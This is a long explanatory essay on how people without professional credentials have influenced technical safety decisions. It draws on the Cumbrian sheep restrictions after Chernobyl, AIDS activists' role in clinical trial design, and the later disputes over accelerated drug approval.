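# Lay Participation in Technical Safety Decisions and What It Has Changed

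## What lay participation means and how to tell whether it changed anything

Lay participation in technical safety decisions means involving people without professional credentials in choices about how to test, contain, release or operate a hazardous or uncertain technology. Patients have taken part in disputes over drug trials, city residents over gene-splicing laboratories, and neighbours over weapons disposal. In the 2020s, AI companies began asking members of the public how their systems should behave. Whether any of this made a technology safer is a factual question that is hard to answer.

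A lay person is anyone without a professional credential in the technical field at issue, so a heart surgeon is a lay person in a decision about reactor cooling. Lay expertise is technical competence or relevant experience that a lay person has gained outside professional training. For example, AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to argue with the researchers who ran them.

### Fact and value in the same decision

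A technical safety decision nearly always contains a factual judgement about how large the risk is and a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. On 13 May officials measured 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open high grazing of north-west England. Anyone with a good detector could check that measurement, but the official limit of 1,000 becquerels also required a value judgement, because setting it meant weighing the safety of people who ate lamb against the livelihoods of people who reared it. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the first restrictions covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock,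 and that the last of them stayed in force for 26 years.

Training in radiation science equips a person to estimate the dose from a lamb chop, but it gives them no special standing to decide how to weigh that dose against a farmer's income. Many observers once expected expert knowledge to take the politics out of such issues, but as Fiorino remarked in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, it has not. Lay people can therefore claim a share in the value judgement without claiming to know any science. The claim that they can also contribute to the facts is bolder and needs evidence.

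### Forms of participation and the power they carry

Lay people have taken part in technical decisions in many ways. They have marched, sued, joined expert committees, spoken in public debates, answered company consultations and, in some places, refused local permits. They have also sat on citizens' panels and assemblies, which are groups, often chosen by lot, that hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

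*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens hold over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for blighted urban neighbourhoods, and was critical of most of what went on there. Her ladder has eight rungs. She did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use the meetings to win support or to correct the people who attend. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to hold power at partnership, where they and officials negotiate rules that neither side can change alone. They hold more under delegated power, where they have most of the seats or a veto, and the most under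 citizen control.

Arnstein wrote about housing and welfare, but her rungs fit technical safety without much strain.

| Form | What lay people can do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Company consultation or public debate | State views that the organiser may use or ignore | Consultation |
| Citizens' panel or assembly | Hear evidence, deliberate, recommend | Consultation or placation |
| Seats on an expert committee | Argue and vote from inside | Placation if officials hand-pick a few members; partnership if members answer to an organised group and share the decision |
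| Local permit or veto | Refuse a project or set conditions | Delegated power |
| Protest or lawsuit | Make it costly to ignore them, or bring in a judge | None |

Arnstein's ladder has no rung for protest, but she gave protest most of the credit for movement up it. About fifteen of the 75 cities in the first round of Model Cities had come to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of these, angry demands brought the city to negotiate. In Philadelphia, a residents' spokesman threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against the city's grant application. The residents won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to hold up any plan until the city had settled its differences with them.

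Protest can also change a decision without giving the protesters a role in making it. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) describes a campaign by the activist organisation Rural Advancement Foundation International against a technique that made crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting seed from their harvest. The campaigners named the technique the "Terminator" after the film, found allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation, and forced the seed company Monsanto to back down.

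Most of the forms in the table carry advisory power, which lets a body recommend. A veto carries binding power, which obliges someone to act on what the body decides. Participation is substantive when it changes a decision, a rule or a practice. Arnstein's own cases show that this can happen on a low rung of the ladder and that a high rung does not guarantee it. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents with overpriced local shops needed lessons in consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. The residents had changed the plan through consultation, which is on the fourth rung.

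### Three reasons for participation, and the Cumbrian sheep

In a much-cited 1990 article on environmental risk, Fiorino gave three arguments for involving lay people. The normative argument is that it is fair, because government by technicians conflicts with democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that it builds trust, because people more readily accept a decision as legitimate if they had a part in it. The substantive argument is that it improves decisions, because lay judgements about risk can be as sound as expert ones, or sounder. The US National Academies adopted these arguments in *Understanding Risk* (1996), their guidance on risk decisions.

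Evidence can test some of these reasons better than others. Accident counts could not refute the argument from fairness. Trust can be measured, but an organisation may earn it through an exercise that doesn't change how it runs its plant. Only the argument from better decisions implies that someone will handle the technology differently, and the best-known case for it comes from the Cumbrian fells.

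Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on in-depth interviews with the hill farmers whose sheep were restricted. On 20 June 1986 the government banned sales for three weeks. A lamb excretes half of its caesium about every twelve days, so an animal at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would drop below 500 in that time if it ate clean grass. Government scientists expected the grass to be clean because clay soil binds caesium chemically and keeps it from the roots. But that result came from alkaline clay, and the fells are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile. Plants took it up, sheep ate the plants, and the levels did not fall. In late July the government made the ban indefinite.

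The farmers did not know the chemistry, although retellings sometimes credit them with knowing better about all of this. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the chemistry and had warned the government at the time, so the mistake about the soil looks like a failure to listen to the right scientists as much as a failure to listen to lay people.

The farmers did know their own ground, grazing and animals. When scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep inside them to test it, the farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fell would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but valley grass is scarce on a hill farm, and one farmer said the pasture would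 "be reduced to a desert in days".

The farmers were right to doubt the official certainty about where the caesium came from, but wrong to rule out Chernobyl. Many suspected that it came instead from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists answered that the ratio of two caesium isotopes, about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material, ruled out Sellafield. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Wynne's evidence is strong on a fairly narrow point, that people without credentials foresaw why a particular trial and a particular piece of advice would fail. His interviews cannot establish how much money or hardship the ministry would have saved by listening.

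### Who counts as an expert, and who sets the question

If a shepherd may correct a radiation scientist, it is not obvious who should be excluded. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called this the problem of extension and tried to find a principled limit. Both are sociologists, and they began with an example from their own field. A sociologist who studies physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After long enough among them, she may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with physicists and follow their disputes. She will rarely gain contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to physics itself.

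On this account, the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists. The officials lacked interactional expertise, the ability to converse in the farmers' field. For two groups to combine what they know, only one has to learn to converse in the other's field, but the scientists seemed unwilling to do so. Collins and Evans suggested that a go-between, perhaps a scientist from Greenpeace, might have put the farmers' case in terms the ministry would have found harder to dismiss.

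They considered "lay expertise" an oxymoron and preferred "experience-based experts". The choice of term matters little as long as "lay" means uncredentialed, not ignorant. Their more important point is that only people with relevant expertise, certified or not, should settle the technical part of a decision, and that such people are found in small groups, not throughout the population. In their view, everyone else, including scientists outside their own specialism, should take part in the political part as citizens or interested parties.

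This works only if someone has already sorted the technical from the political. Experts usually do the sorting, and critics object to that. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, denied ever claiming that the public knows better than scientists. He complained that officials define a dispute, such as one over genetically modified crops, as a dispute about risk, and then attribute any dissent to ignorance of the risk. The dissenters may instead be asking who controls the technology and what it is for. Wynne argued that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the question should be on those matters.

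Jasanoff also argued that experts decide what counts as "objective" analysis, so the political choices in that decision escape public review. Toxicologists, for example, have refined their tests of chemicals but still assume that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. A lay member who joins a committee after it has accepted that assumption can argue about the dose but will have trouble raising the effects of mixtures.

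The later history of the sheep gives the critics some support. For two decades, officials asked how much caesium a lamb contained. In 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, asked instead how large a radiation dose a heavily exposed consumer would receive. It found a dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a usual reference level of 1. Nisbet regards this change of measure as fundamental to ending the restrictions, and reports that officials had until then kept the old limit without questioning it. So a choice that looked purely technical had governed the farmers' working lives. This doesn't count against Collins and Evans's view about who should calculate the dose, but it does mean that lay people who get a say only after the experts have chosen the measure are too late to influence that choice.

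### Four questions about effect

Scholars have often judged participation by standards other than its physical results. Fiorino proposed criteria for a democratic process, and Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, a set of social goals. These have their uses, but a fair and well-informed meeting may still leave everything as it was. Four blunter questions deal with effect:

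1. Did the decision change? Someone chose differently in the case at hand.
2. Did a rule change? A regulation, permit condition or protocol now binds later cases as well.
3. Did daily practice change? People at the bench, on the ward or in the plant work differently.
4. Did safety outcomes change? Fewer people died, fell ill or suffered exposure.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next, because decision-makers can reverse a decision, staff can ignore a rule, and a new practice can have no effect on anyone's health.

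The farmers' warning about the fenced trial fails on the first question because the trial went ahead. Their later dealings with officials had more effect. In 1997 radiation scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with farmers and other groups, including clean feed and pellets of Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the gut's uptake of caesium. The farmers or other parties rejected many of these, and the existing rule stayed, so participation did shape a decision even though the rule didn't change. Nisbet, who co-wrote the scientists' report on the exercise, thinks it worked well, but this is not an independent judgment because Nisbet took part. On outcomes, inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none above the limit. This is good evidence that monitoring the sheep worked, but we can learn little from it about the effect of consulting their owners.

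### The counterfactual problem

Even when a decision clearly changed, it is hard to tell whether participation caused the change, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last sheep controls on 1 June 2012 after a public consultation, and farmers and their unions had been asking for years how long the controls would last. But the agency was also carrying out a routine review, and international guidance of 2007 and 2009 had shifted from fixed contamination limits towards dose, so the controls might well have ended that year without farmers' participation. A few Welsh farmers were uneasy about the change because they feared shoppers would misunderstand it and think less of Welsh lamb.

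Histories, observational studies and experiments offer different ways to judge what would have happened without lay participation. A history can establish the order of events and sometimes the reasons for them. If the minutes of a meeting record an official changing a plan because of a lay member's objection, that is strong evidence about that plan but weak evidence about plans in general, because historians tend to write about cases in which something happened and seldom about hearings that changed nothing.

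Observational studies compare many committees, sites or decisions with more and less lay involvement, so they can show whether a pattern is general. But involvement is not assigned at random, so the groups may differ in other ways that affect safety. Suppose that residents set up watchdog boards only at dangerous plants, which would otherwise have ten accidents each in a decade, and that each board prevents two. Safer plants without boards have five accidents each. The plants with boards still have more accidents, eight compared with five, so the boards look harmful even though they all helped. Boards can also look more effective than they are if well-managed firms are more likely to let their neighbours take part. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but only for those they have thought of and measured.

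Researchers can deal with this in an experiment by choosing at random which groups get lay members. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the lay members. But few governments would choose at random which towns may veto a chemical plant, so experiments tend to test smaller interventions and measure more immediate results, such as the wording of a document or the vote of a panel. Serious accidents are also too rare to count in a short trial. If a plant has one every hundred years on average, and a trial follows fifty plants in each group for two years, the expected number is one accident per group, which is too few to detect even a halving of the risk.

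## How AIDS activists changed the design of clinical trials

By the 1980s, the standard way to test a drug was to assign patients to treatments at random, and Americans with AIDS fought researchers over how they did this. US doctors first recognised the disease in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, destroys the immune system, so patients die of infections and tumours that a healthy body would resist. No treatment of the time did more than slow the disease, and the National Research Council's *The Social Impact Of AIDS In The United States* (1993) reports 133,233 American deaths by the end of 1991.

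### How a trial worked and why patients objected

Since 1962, US law has required a company to show that a drug works, and not only that it is safe, before selling it. Researchers usually did this in three phases. They looked for a safe dose in phase I and for evidence that the drug worked in phase II, then compared it with the standard treatment in phase III. In a randomised trial, they assigned patients at random to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which was an existing drug or a placebo (an inert pill that looks the same). Usually neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. A clear difference between the groups was then evidence that the drug had caused it.

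*Issues in the design and analysis of therapeutic trials* (Babiker, Darbyshire and colleagues, 1998) describes the first randomised trial of a drug against HIV itself, AZT. The trial enrolled 282 patients. Its organisers stopped it in 1986, after patients had taken part for an average of four months, because AZT had substantially reduced deaths. The method gave a clear answer quickly, but it relied on counting deaths among patients given a placebo.

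Researchers had good reasons to insist on rigour. The National Academies' chapter *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* reports that the film star Rock Hudson went to France for the drug HPA-23, which French researchers said had cured several patients. Further experience did not support their claim. Suramin, an old treatment for sleeping sickness, looked strong against HIV until at least two patients died of its effects in a small trial.

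To get a clean comparison, researchers wanted patients who had no other serious disease and took no other medicine. Hardly anyone with advanced AIDS fitted that description. Doctors had identified more than thirty secondary diseases, most patients developed at least three of them, and many took ten or more drugs.

In the late 1980s, Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, had cytomegalovirus retinitis, an infection that blinds people with AIDS. He wanted to join a trial of a drug that he thought might save his sight, but the trial's rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection, which the researchers feared would bias their results. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells his story in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), the standard account of these events. Shortly before he died in 1989, Sutton told a gay newspaper, "You only get to be a pure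 subject once," explaining why his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the best trial when it came.

The rule excluding previously treated patients was harder to defend than it looks, because random assignment spreads such patients across both groups. Admitting them would mostly have made the results noisier, without favouring either drug. Excluding them allowed a smaller trial, but its result applied only to people who had not yet been treated.

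Bans on other medicines could be more dangerous. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) was a manifesto that the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), a protest group founded in 1987, handed out at the international AIDS conference in Montreal that June. It pointed out that private doctors were already routinely giving drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a common complication of AIDS, while federal trials still denied them to participants. A patient could therefore get worse care in a trial than outside one. Some clinical researchers thought that preventing this pneumonia had done more for survival than AZT had.

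The manifesto called placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette". It also argued that they were poor science, because participants took other drugs on the side. This second complaint is a serious statistical one. Suppose a drug cuts deaths during a trial from 20% to 10%. If four in ten of the placebo patients secretly obtain it, 16% of their group will die, and the measured benefit will shrink from ten percentage points to six. Researchers would then need about two and a half times as many patients to detect it.

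### Four ways of gaining credibility

The activists needed researchers to listen, and at first many refused. Epstein interviewed activists, scientists and officials, and identified four ways the activists made themselves credible.

The activists started by learning the science. Mark Harrington of ACT UP's New York chapter had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary that went out to members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers on a single drug and understood none of it until she had read it about ten times. Douglas Richman, a virologist, remembered a talk by Harrington so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated contributor. In Collins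 and Evans's terms, the activists had acquired interactional expertise, something the government's scientists had been unwilling to do on the Cumbrian fells.

Activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients whom the trials needed. Epstein points out that activists, people with AIDS and trial participants were overlapping but distinct groups. But researchers had no better way to find out what patients would tolerate, so they had to deal with the activists who claimed to know.

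Their third method was to combine an ethical argument with a methodological one. Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men. Activists said this was unfair, because a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. They also said it was poor science, because a drug may act differently in women or in people who inject drugs, and some biostatisticians agreed. Researchers who wanted a uniform group of subjects now had to answer both objections, and could not do so just by saying that uniform groups produced cleaner data.

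Finally, the activists took sides in a dispute that experts were already having about what a trial is for. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and an authority on trials, had distinguished two outlooks. People with a "fastidious" outlook want a clean answer, so they choose similar patients and remove as much ambiguity as they can. People with a "pragmatic" outlook want an answer that doctors can use, so they accept the variety of ordinary practice. Researchers can randomise either kind of trial. A fastidious trial of a new AIDS drug would show whether it could work, by testing it in previously untreated patients who were taking nothing else. A pragmatic trial would include the patients doctors actually see, who might be taking ten other medicines, and would show whether prescribing the drug did them any good.

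The ethicist Robert Levine included Feinstein's distinction in a 1986 book. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, learned of it from the book and explained it to his readers in 1988. After that, activists who objected to an entry rule could cite a Yale professor, and researchers had to justify the rule because they could no longer dismiss the objection as ignorance of method.

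### Where the bargaining power came from

Activists needed protests as well as good arguments. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, in October 1988, and as many demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, in May 1990. David Barr of ACT UP told Michigan Public (2019) that the protests began as a release for anger, and that members then saw they could use them to make officials listen to specific proposals. He said the FDA had until then refused even to discuss giving patients access to one experimental drug.

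Researchers also depended on patients in a way that few experts depend on the public. A trial fails if too few people enrol or if participants ignore the instructions, and both were happening. ACT UP counted only about 7,000 Americans who had ever joined an AIDS trial. Some participants had lied about their medical history to get in, or took forbidden drugs during the trial. The manifesto used this dependence to threaten a boycott of any trial that failed to provide treatment for the condition under study. The activists could not push the threat very far, since they wanted the trials to succeed as much as anyone. This also made their offers to help believable to researchers.

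### Seats gained and practice changed

The manifesto demanded full voting membership on every body that made decisions about federal AIDS research. The most important was the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network that ran the publicly funded trials. In November 1989 activists went uninvited to one of its meetings, where Harrington (1993) remembered that they were not warmly welcomed. In July 1990 Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute in charge of the network, announced that activists would be represented on all the network's committees.

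Activists took their places through a new Community Constituency Group, which grew to 24 members. It had voting members on each committee and two positions on the executive committee, and every trial site had to set up a local community advisory board. Activists also gained places on FDA advisory committees and on hospital boards that reviewed research ethics. On Arnstein's ladder this comes close to partnership, because the members answered to an organised group. Because activists never had the final word on any scientific question, Epstein uses a more modest term, "advisory jurisdiction", from Andrew Abbott's 1988 book on the professions.

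The data and safety monitoring board, which sees a trial's results while it is still running and can recommend stopping it, stayed closed to activists. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, thought it unreasonable to ask people from a dying community to see that a drug was working and keep it to themselves. She said so at a large meeting, and nobody objected. Patients now sit on such boards for the large US cancer networks, she noted in a 2024 interview with the Cancer History Project.

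A seat is not yet a change in how anyone runs a trial. On that, the record is more mixed.

| What activists asked for | What researchers did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Broader entry rules | Came to support wider criteria | Epstein reports the shift but does not count the trials |
| More diverse subjects | Publicly endorsed the aim | At the end of 1991, women were under 7% of participants in the federal network's trials |
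| Other medicines allowed | Gradually tolerated them | Many participants had been taking them anyway |
| An end to placebos | Kept them where no treatment worked | By 1994 nearly all treatment activists agreed |

The relaxing of the ban on taking other medicines during a trial owed as much to patients' disobedience as to committee work. According to the National Academies chapter, researchers gave way once they realised that patients were using alternative therapies without reporting them, and that others were refusing to enrol or dropping out because of the ban. Unreported drug use is worse for a trial than recorded use because researchers cannot adjust for it.

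The activists, rather than the researchers, changed their position on placebos. ACT UP had proposed that researchers test new drugs against each other instead of placebos when no approved treatment existed. But if two untried drugs produce the same death rate, the trial cannot show whether both work or neither does. Many activists later called their original position naive.

The clearest example of a protocol that changed under criticism is trial 076, which tested whether AZT could stop a pregnant woman from passing HIV to her child. The paediatricians who designed it planned to give women either AZT or a placebo during the last third of pregnancy. Advocates for women with HIV objected that some of these women needed AZT for their own health and that the plan treated them mainly as a source of infection. Some of the network's own researchers agreed. In September 1990 an FDA committee recommended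 a radical redesign in which women with AIDS or severe immune damage would receive AZT outside the trial, and the others would start AZT or a placebo much earlier in pregnancy. Others also asked for these changes, so the advocates can claim only part of the credit, but the link between their objections and the redesign is unusually easy to see.

It is unclear whether patients were safer as a result. The chapter predicted that trials would take longer to design but then recruit faster and lose fewer people, which is plausible, but it gave no figures to support this. Activists could also misjudge a risk. Project Inform, a San Francisco group, ran its own study of compound Q, a plant extract, without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board. Two patients fell into comas and died shortly after taking it, and the FDA stopped the study. The organisers replied that people were already taking the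 extract on their own and that a study at least meant a doctor was present. The FDA later allowed them to resume with a review board.

### Whether researchers would have changed anyway

Many of the changes that activists won were already normal in cancer trials, as Ellenberg told Epstein in 1994. She had worked at the National Cancer Institute for six years before moving to AIDS research in 1988. Other statisticians made the same move. They might well have brought the looser rules with them even without ACT UP.

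Her later account makes that less likely, at least on the same timetable. She remembered that the doctors who ran the AIDS trials were afraid of the activists and thought they wanted drugs approved without evidence. When she read the manifesto in Montreal, she saw that the activists wanted rigorous research done more efficiently, and she called a meeting of government and Harvard statisticians to discuss it. Two days before the meeting, someone from ACT UP telephoned to insist on coming, and two members attended. The meetings became quarterly, and activists took part even though the network's own sessions were still closed to them. The FDA's *Susan Ellenberg*, a page in the agency's official history, says that the group grew from 25 people to well over a hundred. According to Ellenberg, the researchers adopted many of the activists' ideas and talked them out of others.

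These are a participant's memories, 35 years on, of a period she was proud of, but papers from the time support the outline. Byar, Schoenfeld and colleagues wrote *Design considerations for AIDS trials* (1990) in response to growing pressure from citizen and scientific groups to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP was a co-author of *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS* (Green, Ellenberg and colleagues, 1990), which set out the statistical problems.

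The order of events also suggests that protest doesn't deserve all the credit. By the time of the second big demonstration, in May 1990, statisticians had been talking to activists for months, and Fauci had been holding his own private conversations. The announcement about seats came only two months after the demonstration, so protest may have hastened it. The National Academies chapter reaches no conclusion about whether activists forced their way in or researchers let them in.

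The National Research Council looked at six institutions, including churches and prisons, and concluded that AIDS had not significantly altered their structures or directions. In drug research, it thought AIDS had mostly sped up changes that were already building. But in the same report it called the rethinking of trials and drug regulation the most significant since the Second World War, and it listed greater openness to "outsiders" in science and health care among the few changes it expected to last. These conclusions fit better with the view that activists helped one side win an argument it might otherwise have won only in part, or after an unknown delay, than with the view that they achieved nothing.

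The activists' weakest claim to victory concerns the diversity of trial participants. Women were still scarce in the network's trials almost a year and a half after activists won their seats. The later push to include women also came from Congress, which took up the matter after its auditors reported in 1990 that few federally funded studies, whatever the disease, were following existing guidelines on including women. Harrington himself wrote in 1993 that many of the original criticisms of the network still applied.

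### Whom the activists represented

The leading treatment activists had few scientific credentials but had other advantages. Most were white, middle-class, well-educated men, much like the researchers they dealt with. Gay communities had organisations, money and political experience from earlier campaigns, and included many doctors and scientists. HIV also left many people outwardly healthy for years, which gave them time to study and protest. A poorer or sicker group of patients with equally good objections might have had no influence.

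Their claim to speak for everyone with the disease was therefore open to challenge. One prominent gay researcher asked what right activists had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, said of her own role, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

The activists' backgrounds could affect what they asked for. ACT UP's leaders saw a place in a trial as a benefit that researchers were withholding, but many African Americans had reason to see it as a danger, because in the Tuskegee study government doctors had left some 400 Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The manifesto did demand places for women, drug users, prisoners and the poor, and the Community Constituency Group had to include all the affected communities, but gay men remained dominant. Historians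 may have added to the imbalance. In "AIDS and Objectivity", a review of Epstein's later book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Eric Feldman complained that Epstein wrote of "AIDS activists" in general while following gay activists from a few organisations.

Expertise also divided the movement. A study of the New York chapter distinguished "lay expert" activists, who could argue with virologists, from "lay lay" activists, who could not. Some "lay lay" activists resented a few white men's access to senior officials, and such tensions contributed to splits in several cities. Epstein found little sign that researchers had co-opted the insiders. But as hopes of a quick cure faded, several leading activists, especially on the East Coast, moved towards the fastidious side and began asking for harder data. Others accused them of losing touch with the people they spoke for, and the quarrel soon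 extended to accelerated approval, the faster licensing route that activists had helped to win.

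## What faster drug approval did to the evidence on safety and benefit

Activists helped win two ways for patients to get a drug before researchers had shown that it worked. Parallel track supplies an unproven drug to patients outside its trial while the trial continues. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as a blood cell count, that stands in for illness or death. The company must confirm the benefit later. ACT UP demonstrated at the FDA in 1988 for faster release of drugs, but in 1994 some of its leading members asked the agency to slow down because they thought early release was depriving patients of the evidence they needed.

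### How a drug reaches patients early

David Kessler, then head of the FDA, set out the steps in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994).

| Route | Evidence the FDA asks for | How patients get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug looks promising | Free, usually through private doctors or clinics, while trials continue |
| Treatment IND (1987) | The drug may be effective, and its trials are complete or nearly so | The company may charge, but most insurers do not pay |
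| Accelerated approval (1992) | An effect on a surrogate endpoint | On ordinary sale, with confirmatory trials to follow |
| Traditional approval | Well-controlled trials, typically two, that show a benefit to patients | On ordinary sale |

Parallel track helped people who did not qualify for a trial, such as Terry Sutton, and people who lived too far from a trial site.

To get accelerated approval, a company runs a trial long enough to show a change in the surrogate. For HIV drugs, this was usually the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The FDA then judges whether the change is "reasonably likely" to mean a longer or healthier life. If so, the company can sell the drug but must complete a confirmatory trial that measures illness or deaths. The FDA grants full approval if that trial confirms the benefit, and can withdraw approval if it doesn't or if the company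 never produces a result.

All this depends on the surrogate, and surrogates can mislead. Kessler gave the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a trial, the drugs reduced the irregular beats but raised deaths by 250%. Surrogates can also miss a real benefit. Gamma interferon, a treatment for a rare immune disorder in children, clearly reduced infections but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers were watching.

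### Why trials stall once a drug is on sale

Suppose a drug has an even chance of passing its confirmatory trial and would earn $400 million a year. If the company can't sell the drug until it finishes the trial, finishing adds an average of $200 million a year to its income. If the drug is already on sale, the company is earning the full $400 million, and finishing the trial would cut that to an average of $200 million, so it makes more money by delaying.

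The company may still want a result to persuade insurers or foreign regulators, and if it is sure its drug works, it risks little by finishing the confirmatory trial. Companies therefore have the most reason to delay when their drugs are least likely to work. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) cite research consistent with this in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a review for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US body that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. In that research, late confirmation tended to go with small benefits and safety concerns at the time of approval.

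Once a drug has accelerated approval, patients have less reason to join a trial to confirm its benefit. Few people will accept a random chance of getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. The FDA gave accelerated approval to pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug, in 2009, when no confirmatory trial was under way. As doctors made the drug part of standard care, recruiting became harder, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the confirmatory trial will not finish until 2030.

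### ddI, ddC and d4T

Mark Harrington, the ACT UP activist whose glossary had helped members learn the science, later wrote a participant's account, angry in places, of how the first drugs fared. Harrington (1996) put the number of people who took ddI through parallel track at 16,000, while Kessler gave 26,000.

The FDA approved ddI in October 1991, before the formal rules existed, and used the case as a model for them. The company's application relied on phase I studies of 170 adults and 98 children, which would normally show little about whether a drug works. So the FDA took what Kessler called "a highly unorthodox peek" at a trial that was still running, in which some patients had switched from AZT to ddI and others had stayed on AZT. After eight weeks, the patients on ddI had gained about fifteen CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood (a healthy person has 500 or more), while the counts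 of those on AZT were still falling. In April 1992 the company presented evidence from the finished trial that switching helped patients, though only modestly.

In this case, early access did little harm to the evidence and added to it. Doctors in the parallel track programme sent in safety data on nearly 8,000 people, which helped the FDA reach its decision. But Harrington thought that a much larger trial at the start would have given the answer in six months instead of three years and made parallel track unnecessary. That is a guess, and it assumes that thousands of very ill people would have agreed to have their treatment assigned at random.

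ddC turned out worse. Its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, refused for a long time to offer it through parallel track, and thousands of people bought it from an underground network instead. When the FDA tested underground pills, some contained no ddC and others ten times the recommended dose. In the only solid clinical study, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The case for approval relied on a small study that had split its patients among six groups and hinted that ddC and AZT together might beat AZT. The FDA approved that combination, and Roche promised follow-up studies. According to Harrington, Roche never carried them out. In 1993 a trial by the federal AIDS network found the combination no better than AZT for patients who had already taken AZT.

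Bristol-Myers ran the parallel track for d4T well. It enrolled 27,000 patients, compared two doses and found the lower one safer. But Gregg Gonsalves, an activist on the FDA's advisory panel in May 1994, would not vote for accelerated approval because he thought the confirmatory trial was too small to show whether d4T was better than AZT. By Harrington's account, the results proved him right 18 months later. Harrington also writes that the panel's chair, baffled by the data, asked the head of the FDA's antiviral division whether evidence was required and, when he said it was not, asked whether it was allowed.

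### The fight over saquinavir

In 1994 several companies were testing protease inhibitors, a new class of HIV drug. When Roche prepared to ask for accelerated approval of its drug, saquinavir, fewer than 300 patients had taken it, all for less than six months.

The Treatment Action Group (1994), or TAG, which Harrington and other ACT UP members had formed, objected in a letter to Kessler on 16 June. Activists from three other AIDS organisations also signed. They wrote that too few people had taken saquinavir for anyone to judge its safety, and that nobody knew whether CD4 counts predicted benefit for this class of drug. Because of Roche's conduct over ddC, they did not trust it to run follow-up studies. They also worried that once the FDA had approved saquinavir, researchers would feel ethically bound to test new protease inhibitors against it. If the two drugs then did equally well, the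 result would not show whether either worked, which was the same problem that had changed activists' minds about placebos.

The letter described the harm to patients who have to decide whether to take a drug whose benefit nobody has measured. Those who refuse a drug that works lose time they could have had, and those who take one that doesn't work waste money and may die sooner.

TAG proposed a large, simple trial, "pragmatic" in Feinstein's sense, in place of the usual early-access programme. Anyone with HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells could join. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of two doses of saquinavir or to a placebo. Everyone could also take any older HIV drugs they chose, so nobody in the placebo group had to go untreated. Patients who had run out of standard treatments, or who had fewer than 50 CD4 cells, would get saquinavir under a separate protocol.

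Kessler was astonished when he met the activists. He remembered others like them scaling the walls of the FDA building a few years before. They assured him that they had not come "to drive a spear into the heart of accelerated approval".

Many other activists thought that was exactly what they were doing. Roche faxed the letter to scores of groups, and TAG became, according to Harrington, the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. In August the financial magazine *Barron's* ran a front-page story asking whether there were too many AIDS drugs, with a picture of TAG's Spencer Cox, who had not said there were.

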